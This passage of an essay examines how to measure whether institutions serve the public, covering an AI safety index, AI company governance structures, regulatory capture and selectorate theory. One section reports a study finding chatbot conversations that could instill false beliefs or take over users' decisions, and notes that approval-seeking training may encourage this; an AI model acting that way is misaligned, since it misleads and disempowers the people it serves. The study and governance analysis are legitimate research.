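Differences in weights account for a surprisingly small share of the disagreement, given that weighing one person's gain against another's loss raises deep moral questions. The agencies disagree mainly about how well each firm is doing on the things they both rate, and better data and common definitions could reduce this. But moral judgement also affects scope and some of the choice of measures. For example, an agency that judges working conditions only by court cases will miss workers who are too frightened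 to sue.

Berg and his co-authors also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that gives a firm a high score in one category tends to give it high scores in others. An analyst who admires a firm's climate policy may, for instance, judge its labour practices more leniently. A firm can also quote whichever rating suits it.

These ratings would not measure institutional alignment even if the agencies agreed perfectly, because some agencies mainly assess how environmental and social problems threaten a firm's profits. For example, a factory that poisons a river may pose little financial risk to the firm if the people downstream cannot sue.

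### Grading AI companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) similarly grades nine AI companies on their safety practices, using 37 indicators that range from tests for dangerous capabilities to protections for whistleblowers. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June, and seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0, and each company's overall score is the average of its scores in six areas. One area, existential safety, covers preparation for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

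| Company | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The wide gap between the top and bottom of the table probably reflects a real difference, but the 0.01-point gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud means nothing. The gaps in the middle are harder to judge. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator within an area, and the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

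The choice of indicators also affects the results. One indicator is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be made safe. A company that tests its models thoroughly but opposes such a ban could lose credit because of a policy disagreement.

The biggest weakness is verification. The institute acknowledges that it cannot check companies' claims independently and has to assume their official reports are true. It also finds it hard to tell bad practice from poor disclosure. For example, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it did not answer the survey. Its safety work may have got worse, or the experts may have had less information to judge it by.

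Changes to a company's public pledges are easier to check than its internal tests, because anyone can compare an old pledge with a new one, while outsiders have to rely on the company's account of a test. For example, Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

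### What chatbot conversations can show

Researchers can also study the people who use AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's consumer chatbot, Claude.ai. It looked for conversations that could disempower users by giving them false beliefs, replacing their moral judgements with the chatbot's, or leading them to hand over decisions that should reflect their own values. For example, some users repeatedly asked for complete romantic messages, and the chatbot supplied the wording, the emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them.

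The researchers rated the potential for disempowerment because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. The most common severe form was the potential for false beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Even low rates can mean many cases because there are so many conversations. For example, 100 million conversations would include 50,000 such cases if the rate were one in 2,000.

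In conversations where users had left feedback, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though a change in who leaves feedback could be part of the reason. Some users seemed to suffer actual harm. A few regretted sending messages the chatbot had drafted, and one commented, "it wasn't me".

The study has no comparison group, so it is unclear how much better these users would have done without the chatbot. A friend can also write someone's messages or encourage a conspiracy theory. Two of the study's four authors work at Anthropic, which sells the chatbot. Anthropic gave them access to data that outsiders would struggle to get, and they published some unflattering results, but readers cannot easily check the ratings.

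These results concern individuals more than institutions. The researchers count people as empowered if they see their situation accurately and act on their own values, even if the world around them doesn't fit those values. A woman could meet that standard while living under a government that ignores everything she says. Sharma and colleagues connect their work to gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over their institutions as AI replaces them in work, government and culture. They suggest that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working without AI while expressing human values less faithfully. Studying single conversations can't test whether this will happen.

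In the study, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A company that chooses to train its models to earn users' approval may therefore make disempowerment more likely without intending to.

*Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) proposes a framework for examining such company decisions directly. An analyst would ask who rates the model's answers, how the company settles disagreements between raters, and who writes the principles the model follows. One of its suggested methods is counting phrases in company documents, with "return on investment" as a sign of corporate thinking. A communications team could easily defeat this by changing the wording. Interviews and direct observation, which the paper also suggests, would be harder to fake but require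 the company's cooperation.

### What a sound measure would need

Suppose a country wants to know whether its food-safety agency serves diners or restaurant owners. Food poisoning has fallen by 10% since the agency opened, and the agency claims credit for the drop.

A sound measure compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Food poisoning might have fallen without stricter inspections, for example, because people bought better refrigerators. To check, the government could choose at random which towns get stricter inspections this year and which get them next year, and then compare the two groups. The experiments on social media feeds used random assignment for the same reason. Random assignment is rarely possible for larger changes, such as a new constitution. Researchers can instead compare similar countries before and after one of them changes its rules, but they should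 be less confident in the answer.

The measure should also give special attention to cases in which serving the public meant acting against the institution's own interests, such as closing the kitchen of the town's largest employer, because good conduct that requires no sacrifice is weak evidence. For an AI company, such a case might be a decision to delay a profitable model. These cases are rare, and researchers who choose them after seeing the results can easily find whatever they expect, so they should write down in advance which cases will count. Even that would not have prevented the problem Enns found in Gilens's work, so it is also worth testing the method on artificial data where the right answer is known.

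An institution should not supply the only evidence about its performance or choose who assesses it. For example, hospital records of food poisoning are better evidence of how well a food safety agency is working than the agency's own inspection scores. For AI companies, it is hard to find assessors who have both independence and access. The Future of Life Institute chooses its own reviewers but depends on what companies disclose. Anthropic's researchers can study conversations that outsiders cannot see, but they work for the company. Outside researchers with a legal right to see internal records could have both independence and access.

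Finally, a measure of alignment has to remain accurate once people know about it. Goodhart's law predicts that people will try to improve their score on a measure without improving what it is meant to track. If a health agency announces its restaurant inspections, kitchens will be clean on those days. Secret criteria would be harder to game, but restaurant owners could not challenge an unfair one, and the public could not tell whether the agency had applied them equally. It would be better to publish the criteria and choose the restaurants and dates at random. The same approach could work for AI companies if an outside auditor published its standards in advance but waited until it arrived to choose which internal tests and decisions to examine.

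## Firms: profit, public-benefit charters and the AI companies

A firm that could make money only by serving people well would need little correction. Economists since Adam Smith have argued that many firms are roughly in this position, and they can state fairly precisely when this is true.

Suppose a kettle costs £20 to make, and ten households would buy one for at most £10, £20, £30 and so on up to £100 respectively. If several firms compete, the price falls to about £20. Without any survey or vote, every household that values a kettle at more than its cost gets one, and together they gain £360.

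Profit-seeking serves buyers well largely because firms compete. A single seller could make a profit of at most £200, which it would earn by charging £60 and selling to five households. Three others would have paid more than £20 but go without, and the total gain to buyers and seller falls to £300. Buyers also have to know what they are getting. If nobody can tell in the shop whether a kettle has a safety cut-off, a firm that leaves it out can undercut the firms that fit it. And prices have to cover harm to outsiders. If making each kettle does £15 of soot damage to the neighbours, a household that values a kettle at £30 gains £10 by buying one at £20, while the neighbours lose £15.

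The AI industry only partly meets these conditions. A few developers compete hard, but customers can't inspect a model before paying for it, and much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never used it.

### Friedman and shareholder welfare

In a 1970 New York Times Magazine essay, the economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of profit as a company's purpose. He argued that a chief executive works for the shareholders. If she cuts pollution further than the law requires, she spends money that belongs to shareholders, customers or staff. In effect she levies a tax and decides how to spend it, though nobody elected her to do either. Shareholders can donate their dividends to causes they choose themselves, such as clean air or a hospital.

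Friedman still expected companies to obey the law and ethical custom, compete openly and avoid fraud. That leaves governments to price the harms companies cause, so his argument depends on how well the laws do this. It is weakest where technology changes faster than legislation or where companies help to write the rules.

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales pointed out in 2017 that Friedman's division of labour also fails when it is cheaper to prevent a harm than to undo it. Suppose a chemical company can save £1 million by dumping waste in a river, which does £3 million of damage to a town downstream. Even if the shareholders gave the town the whole £1 million, it would still be £2 million worse off. Hart and Zingales therefore want companies to maximise their shareholders' welfare, which includes their concern for other people, rather than the market value of their shares. Shareholders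 would vote on choices such as whether to dump the waste.

Shareholders could reject the dumping in such a vote even if they are fairly selfish. Someone who owns 1% of the company gains £10,000 from the dumping, while everyone else, including the other shareholders, is £2.01 million worse off in total. She will vote against dumping if she cares about a stranger's pound one two-hundredth as much as her own.

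But the same woman may sell her shares to someone who will dump the waste. If a bidder offers slightly more than the market price, her 1% is unlikely to decide whether the bid succeeds, so she may as well take the money. When enough shareholders reason this way, a bidder who plans to pollute can take over a company that had been clean. Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift.

Shareholders are also unrepresentative of the people a company affects. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold, and the interests of the town downstream count only as far as shareholders sympathise with it. Shareholder votes also achieve little where a founder controls most of them, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Meta pushed back for years against shareholders who tried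 to raise the issue of children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety.

### What leaders obtain for stakeholders

Supporters of stakeholder governance would let a company's leaders weigh the interests of workers, customers, suppliers and neighbours directly. In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, published a commitment to all these groups, signed by 181 executives. The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked the executives' companies who had approved the decision to sign. Only one of the 48 companies that answered reported that its board had, which suggests that most did not expect the statement to change much.

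Bebchuk, Tallarita and Kobi Kastiel looked for stronger evidence in *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021). More than 30 American states have laws, mostly passed during the takeover battles of the 1980s, that allow directors to consider stakeholders when they sell a company. They examined more than 100 sales of companies to private equity firms under these laws over two decades. Private equity buyers often borrow heavily and cut costs, so workers and creditors had good reason to want protection, and directors had the legal freedom and the bargaining power to ask for it.

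The directors obtained gains for shareholders, and often payments or continued jobs for themselves and their executives, but very little for anyone else. Some agreements kept employees' pay steady for a transitional period, but this offered little protection where the buyer could still dismiss them. The same three researchers found a similar pattern in more than 100 large deals made during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many chief executives were talking about stakeholders.

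The study covers only companies that their directors sold, so it would miss a board that used its freedom to turn down a buyer who planned to close factories. Leaders may also treat workers better in ordinary years, when they still need them, than when they are selling the company and leaving. But the findings undermine the idea that permission to protect workers is enough. Shareholders chose the directors and could sue them, and executives' pay often depended on the share price, while workers had no comparable power over either group.

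### The public benefit corporation

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation have limited freedom to put a mission above shareholders. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence at the classified-advertising website Craigslist. The controlling shareholders, founder Craig Newmark and chief executive Jim Buckmaster, had argued that the measure would help preserve the site's culture of public service. The judge held that a for-profit company's directors could not pursue that aim at the expense of shareholder value.

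Directors' duty to shareholders is strictest when a company is for sale. In an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk's offer was so high, Gadinis says, that Twitter's directors would have breached this duty by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum.

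In 2013, Delaware created the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter must name a specific public benefit. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the benefit named in the charter. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, its board could have weighed the effect of a sale on public debate against the price.

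The law doesn't specify how much weight directors must give each interest. Directors meet their duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and reach a decision that some person of sound judgement might approve. A board can usually defend either delaying a dangerous product for a year or releasing it. The public-benefit form therefore protects directors who want to serve the public but does little to make others do so.

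The company must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board chooses the standards for measuring this. Unless the charter requires it, the company does not have to publish the report or have anyone outside check it.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Workers, customers and the people the public benefit is meant to help have no such right, although they can still sue under other laws if the company injures them. A shareholder who wins also gains little, because the case is meant to make directors give more weight to other people's interests. The charter can protect directors from paying damages for balancing interests poorly, so a court is likely to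 do no more than order them to act differently.

A company can also give up its public-benefit status. Since 2020, Delaware has required only a majority of the voting shares to approve the change, unless the company's charter requires more. Musk's AI company, xAI, started as a public benefit corporation under a similar Nevada law and had dropped the status by May 2024 without announcing it publicly.

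The public-benefit form has little track record at a large scale. The Associated Press report names the glasses retailer Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems as publicly traded examples, all far smaller than the leading AI companies.

### Alphabet

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of all the votes through shares that carry ten votes each, and no trust or foundation has authority over them.

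DeepMind says on its website that its mission is to build AI responsibly for humanity's benefit, but nobody can enforce this. After Google bought the company in 2014, DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. In 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, but it removed that promise from its principles in 2025. Alphabet's management could do this alone. Critics also accuse Google of abandoning the motto "Don't Be Evil", which it had featured in its 2004 share prospectus.

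One advantage of the ordinary structure is that Alphabet can pay for research out of advertising profits, so DeepMind does not have to seek new investors every few months. DeepMind has also given away very valuable work, including the predicted shapes of more than 200 million proteins. No charter required this, but Page and Brin could afford it and did not have to justify it to a majority of the other shareholders.

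### OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power they wanted, so they set up a subsidiary that could take investment but capped the returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their money, and anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to the mission.

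The board used its power in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. It said he had not been consistently candid with the board but gave few details. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Employees were also waiting for a sale of staff shares that could have made many of them rich. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

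A law firm that OpenAI hired to review Altman's dismissal concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that his conduct did not require his removal, so the outcome was not simply a defeat for safety. The episode illustrates the difference between formal and real authority. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, but they could not run OpenAI without its staff and Microsoft's computers.

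In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. Because a nonprofit holds its assets for a charitable purpose, state attorneys general can step in when it tries to give them up. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, examined the plan. In May 2025, after discussions with them, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

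The present structure took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, with a right to more shares if the company's value rises enough. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors got the rest. The caps on returns disappeared. In return for not opposing the change, the attorneys general obtained several conditions:

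- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's safety and security committee can stop the release of a model.
- The committee's chair does not sit on the company's board, but may attend its meetings.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

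The second condition goes further than Delaware law, under which directors would normally weigh safety against profit. But the foundation's directors were mostly supervising themselves when the structure began, because all of them except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. The foundation also holds most of its wealth in OpenAI shares, so stopping a profitable model reduces the money it has for its charitable work.

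OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public. It filed preliminary papers in June 2026, but Altman announced in September that the company had put off the offering. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, he gave safety concerns as the reason.

### Anthropic

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and its charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of stock.

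| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, which the seven founders own (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects the "Class T" directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | None |
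| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created in 2023, has seats for five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Four are filled, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Neil "Buddy" Shah runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine leads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke once chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist at Harvard. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the expertise it wants in trustees, but none of the four built their reputation in that field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

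Founder LLC votes its single Class F share as a majority of the founders decides. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder has one vote, so any four of the seven can decide most shareholder votes. Together the founders own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but doing so would not reduce their voting power. If they can't reach a majority, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. The Class F share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, so if only three remain, two of them could still control the vote.

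The founders' control was a late addition. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's comparison of seven drafts of the filing, found no founder share in the first draft, which gave control to the trust.

#### Who controls the board

Press accounts differ on how much power the trust still has. Several report that it chooses four of the seven directors. The Associated Press reports that the trust elects three directors by itself and the founders' votes decide another three. In its account, the trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Anthropic's registration statement is consistent with both accounts. Its cover states that the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove the Class T directors, who form a majority. Anthropic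 presumably included "generally" because of the seventh seat.

Suppose the three directors whom the trust alone elects want to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, because he released a model too early. As NDTV Profit points out, the trust cannot dismiss him itself and has to act through the board. Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, hold two of the three seats that the founders' votes decide. If all three of those directors back him, the seventh director has the deciding vote. The two sides have to agree on who holds that seat, because the trust cannot replace the director unless the nominating committee agrees, and the founders cannot install an ally unless the trust nominates someone first.

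Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to have independent directors on their nominating committees. Reuters reported, in an article carried by KSL, that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power to elect most of the board makes it a "controlled company". Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a co-founder, on the committee, which helps the founders limit the trust's control of the board.

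The founders may also be able to abolish the trust. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), which carries an NPR story, this would take a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights and the approval of all seven founders, so any one founder could block it. Both Tallarita, whom NPR interviewed, and Mowshowitz describe this as an alliance between the founders and employees, so the employees' Class E votes probably count.

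An employee vote could go either way. By NPR's figures, about 5,300 employees hold a combined $232 billion in equity, which gives them a strong reason to dislike a trust that delays profitable models. But Mowshowitz reports that employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

#### The share sale

Anthropic sold shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, above its planned range of $70 to $78. It raised $81.3 billion, the most in any initial public offering. At $83 a share, the company was worth $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Trading opened the next day at $111.50, the price behind headlines about a $2 trillion company. By mid-afternoon the shares were trading at around $95, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

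Anthropic told the new shareholders in the filing that they generally cannot affect the result of any vote. It also warned that the structure makes an unwanted takeover harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* (2026). When the Class F share lapses, the board will switch to staggered three-year terms, so a buyer would need more than one annual election to replace its members.

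Investors can still apply pressure through Anthropic's share price, which affects the wealth of everyone who works there. Anthropic has also promised to spend more than $450 billion on computing by 2030, so it needs its models to keep selling. That commitment is a greater burden than its net loss of about $80 billion in the first half of 2026. Accounting rules required it to record $72.4 billion of that loss because notes it had sold to investors rose in value.

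### Who can enforce the mission

A mission is hard to enforce if the people with power to do so lack information, or would pay for the decision themselves.

| | Who can act | What they can see | What acting costs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, if they choose to | Whatever they ask management for | Part of their own fortunes |
| OpenAI: foundation | Its directors and safety committee | Internal safety work | A fall in the value of the foundation's main asset |
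| OpenAI: attorneys general | Two elected officials | Advance notice of governance changes, and what they can obtain by investigating | Staff time, at taxpayers' expense |
| Anthropic: trust | The trustees | What the company and its directors tell them | No money, but perhaps a fight with the founders |
| Anthropic: founders | A majority of the seven | Nearly everything | Part of their own fortunes |
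| Either public benefit corporation: shareholders | Those with enough shares to sue | Company reports and public filings | Legal fees, and perhaps a lower share price |

The trustees have the least conflict of interest, but the founders know the most about Anthropic's models. The founders also have the most to lose financially, with stakes worth around $20 billion each. Their charitable pledges reduce this conflict but don't remove it, because someone who plans to give the money away may want a high share price just as much as someone who plans to spend it on themselves.

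Going public makes it much easier for shareholders to sue Anthropic, because it lowers the stake they need from 2% of the company, worth about $30 billion at the offer price, to $2 million, or about 24,100 shares. Several shareholders can pool their shares to reach that threshold. OpenAI's shareholders still need the full 2%, worth $10 billion at its October 2025 valuation.

The attorneys general are the only enforcers in the table who answer to the general public. They have authority over OpenAI because it started as a charity. They have no comparable role at Anthropic or Alphabet, where outsiders have to rely on general law and regulation.

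### Whether the structures change conduct

Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, studied the three companies for the AI Now Institute, which researches AI in the public interest. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares each company's legal structure with its actual practices. Alphabet is her example of an ordinary corporation, OpenAI of a company whose structure has changed, and Anthropic of a public benefit corporation with a trust. All three claim to benefit humanity and start from the view that AI matters too much to leave to ordinary corporate incentives. If legal structure had a strong effect, the three companies should behave differently.

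Lévesque concludes that all three companies end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". She argues that this happens because training and running large models takes so much capital that each company has to keep investors interested, whatever its charter requires. She expects the incentive to put the mission first to weaken further as the companies go public.

OpenAI's history fits this well. It moved from no investors to capped returns and then to uncapped returns, each time because it wanted more money. But three companies are a small sample, and they all compete with one another, so comparing them can't easily show whether their structures do nothing or have an effect that competition overwhelms. Reformers should not bother with charters if structures do nothing, but if competition is overwhelming them, a rule that slowed every company at once might let the charters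 work.

Her conclusion also covers "any" tension, so a single clear exception would refute it. Several of Anthropic's decisions are candidates. It told investors that it had chosen not to build image and video generators, which would have sold well, to save computing power for research and safety. In April 2026 it restricted its Mythos model to selected partners because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. In June it released a related model, Fable 5, for general use with extra safeguards. It also refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Negotiations broke down in February 2026, and the government then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

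Not offering image generators is the weakest case, because a company short of computing power might make the same choice to sell more software for programmers. Restricting Mythos delayed revenue, but it also advertised that Anthropic had an exceptionally powerful model. Gadinis attributes the delay to the agreement between the trust and the founders, and adds that they felt ahead of their rivals at the time. The dispute with the Pentagon is harder to explain by profit. Anthropic may have gained some goodwill from the public and its own staff, but it opposed a powerful customer and risked losing other customers that depended on government contracts.

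Even a clear sacrifice would not prove that the structure caused it, because the founders have run Anthropic throughout and might have done the same in an ordinary corporation. The trust has not yet overruled the founders, and no new owners have wanted to drop the mission and been unable to. Those are the cases in which the structure's effect would be easiest to see.

The companies' best argument is that a developer has to succeed commercially to have any influence. Amodei describes Anthropic's approach as a middle way between leaving the technology to authoritarian powers and building it recklessly fast. On this view, investors' money pays for safety research, and a careful company that succeeds pushes others to compete on safety. The argument has some force, since a company without leading models could not have restricted one. But it also supports almost any commercial decision, because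 nearly everything that brings in money helps the company stay influential.

#### The commitment to pause

Anthropic relied on a version of this argument in February 2026, the same month it refused the Pentagon. Since 2023 its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development of more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. That month it replaced the policy, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that Anthropic would not help anyone if it stopped training models while others raced ahead.

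He may be right. If four developers are equally reckless and the only careful one stops, the world loses the careful one and gains little time. The baker who pays for a smoke filter and goes out of business has the same problem. But the commitment now lapses when the race is closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Pausing is much easier for a company with a large lead, and Anthropic judges for itself whether it has one.

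The old commitment was weaker than it looked, because Anthropic had made it in a company policy, not in its charter, and could change it without a shareholder vote or outside consent. The trust's remedy was, and still is, to change the directors. This supports Lévesque's view but doesn't prove it, because a trustee who cared only about humanity might have accepted Kaplan's reasoning.

On the day of the listing, Amodei made a new written promise that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* (2026) also quotes his pledge not to bend to business or political pressure. Mowshowitz, however, reads the registration statement as committing Anthropic to accept outside evaluators unilaterally, but to slow down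 only if the rest of the industry does. Amodei's promise sets no deadline or test, so it would be hard to show that he had broken it.

Public listing does give outsiders new ways to check such promises. In her summary of the report, *Coming Soon*, Lévesque (2026) points to shareholder activism and to the stricter duties that securities law places on listed companies. Activists have at most 49.9% of the votes, so they cannot outvote united founders, but they can ask awkward questions in public. Investors can also sue over misleading statements, and a company that fabricates safety tests would face the same kind of claim that Wells Fargo faced over its sales figures.

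Securities law, though, protects people who buy shares. A company can meet its duties under that law by describing a danger honestly and then going ahead. Anthropic has warned investors that its safeguards may be inadequate and that people may get around them. That warning would help it defend a suit by a shareholder who lost money after a disaster. The people harmed in the disaster would need a different kind of case, such as the one a coalition of advocacy groups has brought against Anthropic and other developers. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that the groups allege the companies knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm.

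## Governments: why they serve their populations, and what changes if AI replaces human work

Anyone who sues an AI company needs a court to hear the case and, if the law has a gap, a legislature to fill it. Courts and legislatures are part of a government, which has power over far more people than any firm does. It can tax, imprison and conscript people who never chose to deal with it and can't easily leave. Many governments still vaccinate children, run schools and give up power after losing an election.

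Governments serve their populations partly because voters can remove a government they dislike. Courts also enforce rights, which can protect people even from a government that most voters support. Governments also need people, because workers pay much of the tax, and soldiers, police officers and clerks carry out orders. Elections and rights constrain a government, while it depends on workers and soldiers as a bakery depends on customers.

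These supports often rely on one another. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Lawmakers climbed over fences and, within about three hours, voted to cancel the decree. Commanders later testified that Yoon had ordered them to drag lawmakers out of the chamber, which they had not done. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. The constitution gave parliament the right to cancel martial law, but lawmakers would have struggled to use it if the soldiers had cleared the chamber.

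Governments' dependence on their people may also help explain how people gained political rights. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) follows the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that rulers became more responsive because they needed taxpayers and soldiers. Britain, for example, gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918, after conscripting millions of them for the First World War. But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without any such war, so the need for soldiers can't be the whole explanation.

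### Capture by industry

A government can have fair elections and independent courts while one of its agencies works mainly for the industry it regulates, which economists call capture. The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. He listed four favours they seek from the state: money, barriers to new competitors, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices.

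Stigler's main example was the American quota on imported oil, which raised the cost of petroleum products by at least $5 billion a year. He reckoned that $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry, but refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer who opened a refinery.

Voters put up with the quota partly because its cost was spread across so many people. The United States had just over 200 million people, so $5 billion came to about $25 each, too little to justify a week of studying oil policy. The refiners had much more at stake. Stigler thought that an informed public would have rejected the quota in a direct vote, but referendums on every such scheme would be far too expensive. Voters instead elect representatives and give them wide discretion.

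Stigler also studied truck weight limits in the early 1930s, when railways were losing business to trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states, the limits on four-wheeled trucks were higher where farms had more trucks and where rail journeys were longer, which made trucks less of a threat to the railways. The limits were also higher where roads were better, which fits regulatory capture less well because protecting weak roads from heavy trucks is in the public's interest.

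Stigler's conclusion is now closely associated with the phrase "regulatory capture", although *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, by Carrigan and Coglianese, points out that he never used it in the article. His conclusion was too sweeping. A ProMarket essay for the article's fiftieth anniversary lists overclaiming as the first of the article's five main weaknesses. Stigler had complained that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in any new major airline since 1938. But Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, against the wishes of most of the big airlines, and later abolished the board.

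Partial capture is more common than Stigler's rule suggests, and harder to spot. According to the blog Conversable Economist (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman takes a more moderate view, observing that a rule can improve safety and still favour large firms. The American banking reforms of 2010, for example, were meant to make banks safer, but their high fixed costs led many small banks to close.

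Capture weakens elections because voters can't punish it if they don't notice it. It weakens legal protection when an industry helps write the rules that courts enforce. It can also make a government's dependence work against the public. A government that gets a third of its revenue from one industry has a strong reason to favor that industry, even when voters want something else.

### The winning coalition

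Selectorate theory applies a similar logic to a country's leader. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) assume that leaders want to stay in power. To do so, a leader needs the support of a group called the winning coalition, which may include millions of voters in a democracy but only a few generals and party officials in a dictatorship.

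Suppose a ruler has a budget of 100. The ruler can spend it all on a public good, such as clean water, that is worth 2 to every person in the country, or divide it among the members of the winning coalition. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use the same example with numbers ten times as large.

| Size of winning coalition | Private payment per member | Value of clean water per member | What members prefer |
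|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2 | Private payments |
| 50 | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | Clean water |

The switch comes at 50 members, where an equal share of the budget is worth as much as the water. If the country has 1,000 people, the water is worth 2,000 in total, 20 times as much as the private payments. A ruler with a coalition of 10 will still choose the payments, even without ill will towards the other 990 people. A kinder ruler who chose the water could lose the coalition to a rival who offered cash.

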